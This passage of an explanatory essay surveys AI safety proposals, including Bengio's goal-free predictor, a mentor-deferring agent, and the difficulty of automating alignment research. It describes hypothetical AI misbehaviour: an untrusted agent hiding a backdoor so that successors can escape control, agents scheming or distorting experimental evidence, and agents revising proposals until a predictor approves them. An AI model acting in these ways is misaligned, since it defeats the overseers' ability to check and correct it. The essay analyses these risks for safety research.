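The last reply is more reassuring about safety than about usefulness, because much of a vaccination campaign consists of dealing with people. An agent unsure how parents would react to a letter might need an official to approve every letter.

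Money is also an obstacle. Bengio said the mathematical guarantee requires training a network from scratch, which would cost billions at full scale. According to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), LawZero has since received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany. In the meantime, LawZero plans to train small models from scratch and fine-tune larger existing ones, although fine-tuning gives up the guarantee. A fair comparison is also difficult, because Bengio's team found that most of the open models it tried lost benchmark performance after almost any fine-tuning. Bengio suspects their developers had trained them to do well on the benchmarks.

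*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), by another group, proves results about a different kind of Bayesian agent, which hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty suggests that optimising would be risky. In the long run, its average performance is at least about as good as the best mentor's. While following its own optimising plan, the agent also will not trigger an event that is simple enough to describe until a mentor has triggered such an event. For instance, if no official ever closed a hospital, the agent should not be the first to do so. The values come from the mentors' behaviour, including their mistakes, so one bad decision by an official could end the protection for that kind of event. The agent is also an idealisation that no computer can run exactly, and the problem of unsafe successors remains open.

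### Who does the research?

Somebody has to design these agents and check whether they are safe. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that AI companies plan to use AI for AI research, and Wiblin thought they were on course to fully automate that research, with the AI monitoring itself.

Bengio considers this trend the most dangerous bet the companies are making. An untrusted agent that writes code for the next generation could hide a backdoor in software too complicated for anyone to read in full, and that backdoor could later help its successors escape control. He asked the companies not to use untrusted AI to design new AI.

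Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), though he describes many ways to fail. He considers a plan to first build an AI good enough at alignment research to help make its more capable successors safe. People would have to judge its work, and he distinguishes two ways to do so. They can evaluate the output, such as a proof or a report of an experiment, or they can evaluate the process that produced it, including the AI and how its developers built it. Most real evaluation mixes the two.

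Suppose an AI proposes a new way to train the campaign agent. Researchers could judge the output by checking the reasoning and repeating the experiments, until the proposal becomes too difficult for them. They could judge the process by studying the AI's training and its record on problems with known answers, but they would then have to trust that its good work carries over to problems nobody can check. Carlsmith thinks that experiments on an AI's behaviour can provide strong evidence about whether it does, as long as the AI is not deliberately distorting that evidence.

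A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research* explains why alignment may be harder to automate than the research that makes AI more capable. People can ultimately judge capability research by measures such as revenue or chip production, but judging alignment research depends on human judgment, which may be faulty. Developers can also usually recover from a failed attempt to make an AI more capable, whereas a failure of alignment may be permanent.

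Even an honest research agent could mislead its users. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) criticises a plan to hand over research gradually. In this plan, developers confirm that their current agents are not scheming, use them to build safety cases for the next generation, and hand over the main responsibility once agents outperform people at all the relevant tasks. But much alignment research has no clear standard of success, and human judgment about it is systematically flawed. The resulting errors may go unnoticed and together produce a convincing safety case for a dangerous system.

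Suppose research agents review a design ten times without lying, and each review has a 20 per cent chance of missing a serious flaw. If the reviews are independent, all ten will miss it in about one case in ten million. If the agents share a blind spot that covers 5 per cent of serious flaws, all ten will miss the flaw in at least one case in 20. A developer who assumed independence would then underestimate the risk by a factor of about 500,000.

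### A predictor in place of a research agent

A predictor without goals would have no reason to plant a backdoor or hold back its best work. It would also be easier to use as a check, because developers could ask it how likely another system's code is to contain a backdoor. Many experiments on small models finish within days, so developers could compare thousands of the predictor's forecasts with results before relying on it for a larger design.

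Some of the errors that Bowkis and colleagues describe would remain, since they don't depend on the agent's motives. "This safety case is good" is not a valid query, so somebody has to replace it. "Expert reviewers will find no error within a year" is valid, but it is about the reviewers, who may share a blind spot. "Every step of the argument follows from the ones before" is closer to what developers want to know, but they may be unable to check the answer.

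*Automation collapse* distinguishes several levels of reliance on AI for safety work. At one level, AIs write a method for producing safe systems and people check it only by experiment. It argues that experiments alone are not enough to give people confidence in the method, and that they must either understand it or already have good reason to trust the whole system that produced it. At the highest level, people trust the AIs to know when they are right and do not check the results. Developers are at that level if they accept a 97 per cent probability that a new agent is safe without understanding why, even if the number comes from a predictor with no goals.

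A predictor also doesn't do the research by itself. Something has to think of the designs and run the experiments. The 2025 proposal includes a partial solution, a generator that suggests experiments likely to distinguish between competing theories. It favours experiments with a high information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty:

information gain = uncertainty before − average uncertainty after.

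Suppose developers think it equally likely that the campaign agent is honest out of habit or only because it recognises tests. One experiment would produce a lie 10 per cent of the time under the first theory and 90 per cent under the second. Its information gain is 0.53 bits, where 1 bit would settle the question. Another experiment, with probabilities of 40 and 60 per cent, would yield only 0.03 bits. To train the generator with little computation, Bengio and colleagues would sample a theory, have the Scientist AI simulate an experiment's result, and use many such simulations to train a second network to estimate the gain.

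This answers part of the old objection that a system limited to answering questions will learn more slowly than an agent. But gathering information is itself a goal, as Bengio acknowledged to 80,000 Hours, and the most informative experiment may be cruel or dangerous. The generator would need its own guardrail, and people would have to decide which experiments are unacceptable no matter how much they would reveal.

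Developers will probably combine the two, letting agents write the proposals while a predictor assesses them. That uses the agents' speed and gives people an assessment from a system with no goals. But if the agents can revise each proposal until the predictor approves it, its approval becomes a reward again, and more of the proposals will be ones it approves by mistake. Developers could limit revisions and withhold some tests from the agents, but they would have to do so while competitors let their own agents revise without limit.
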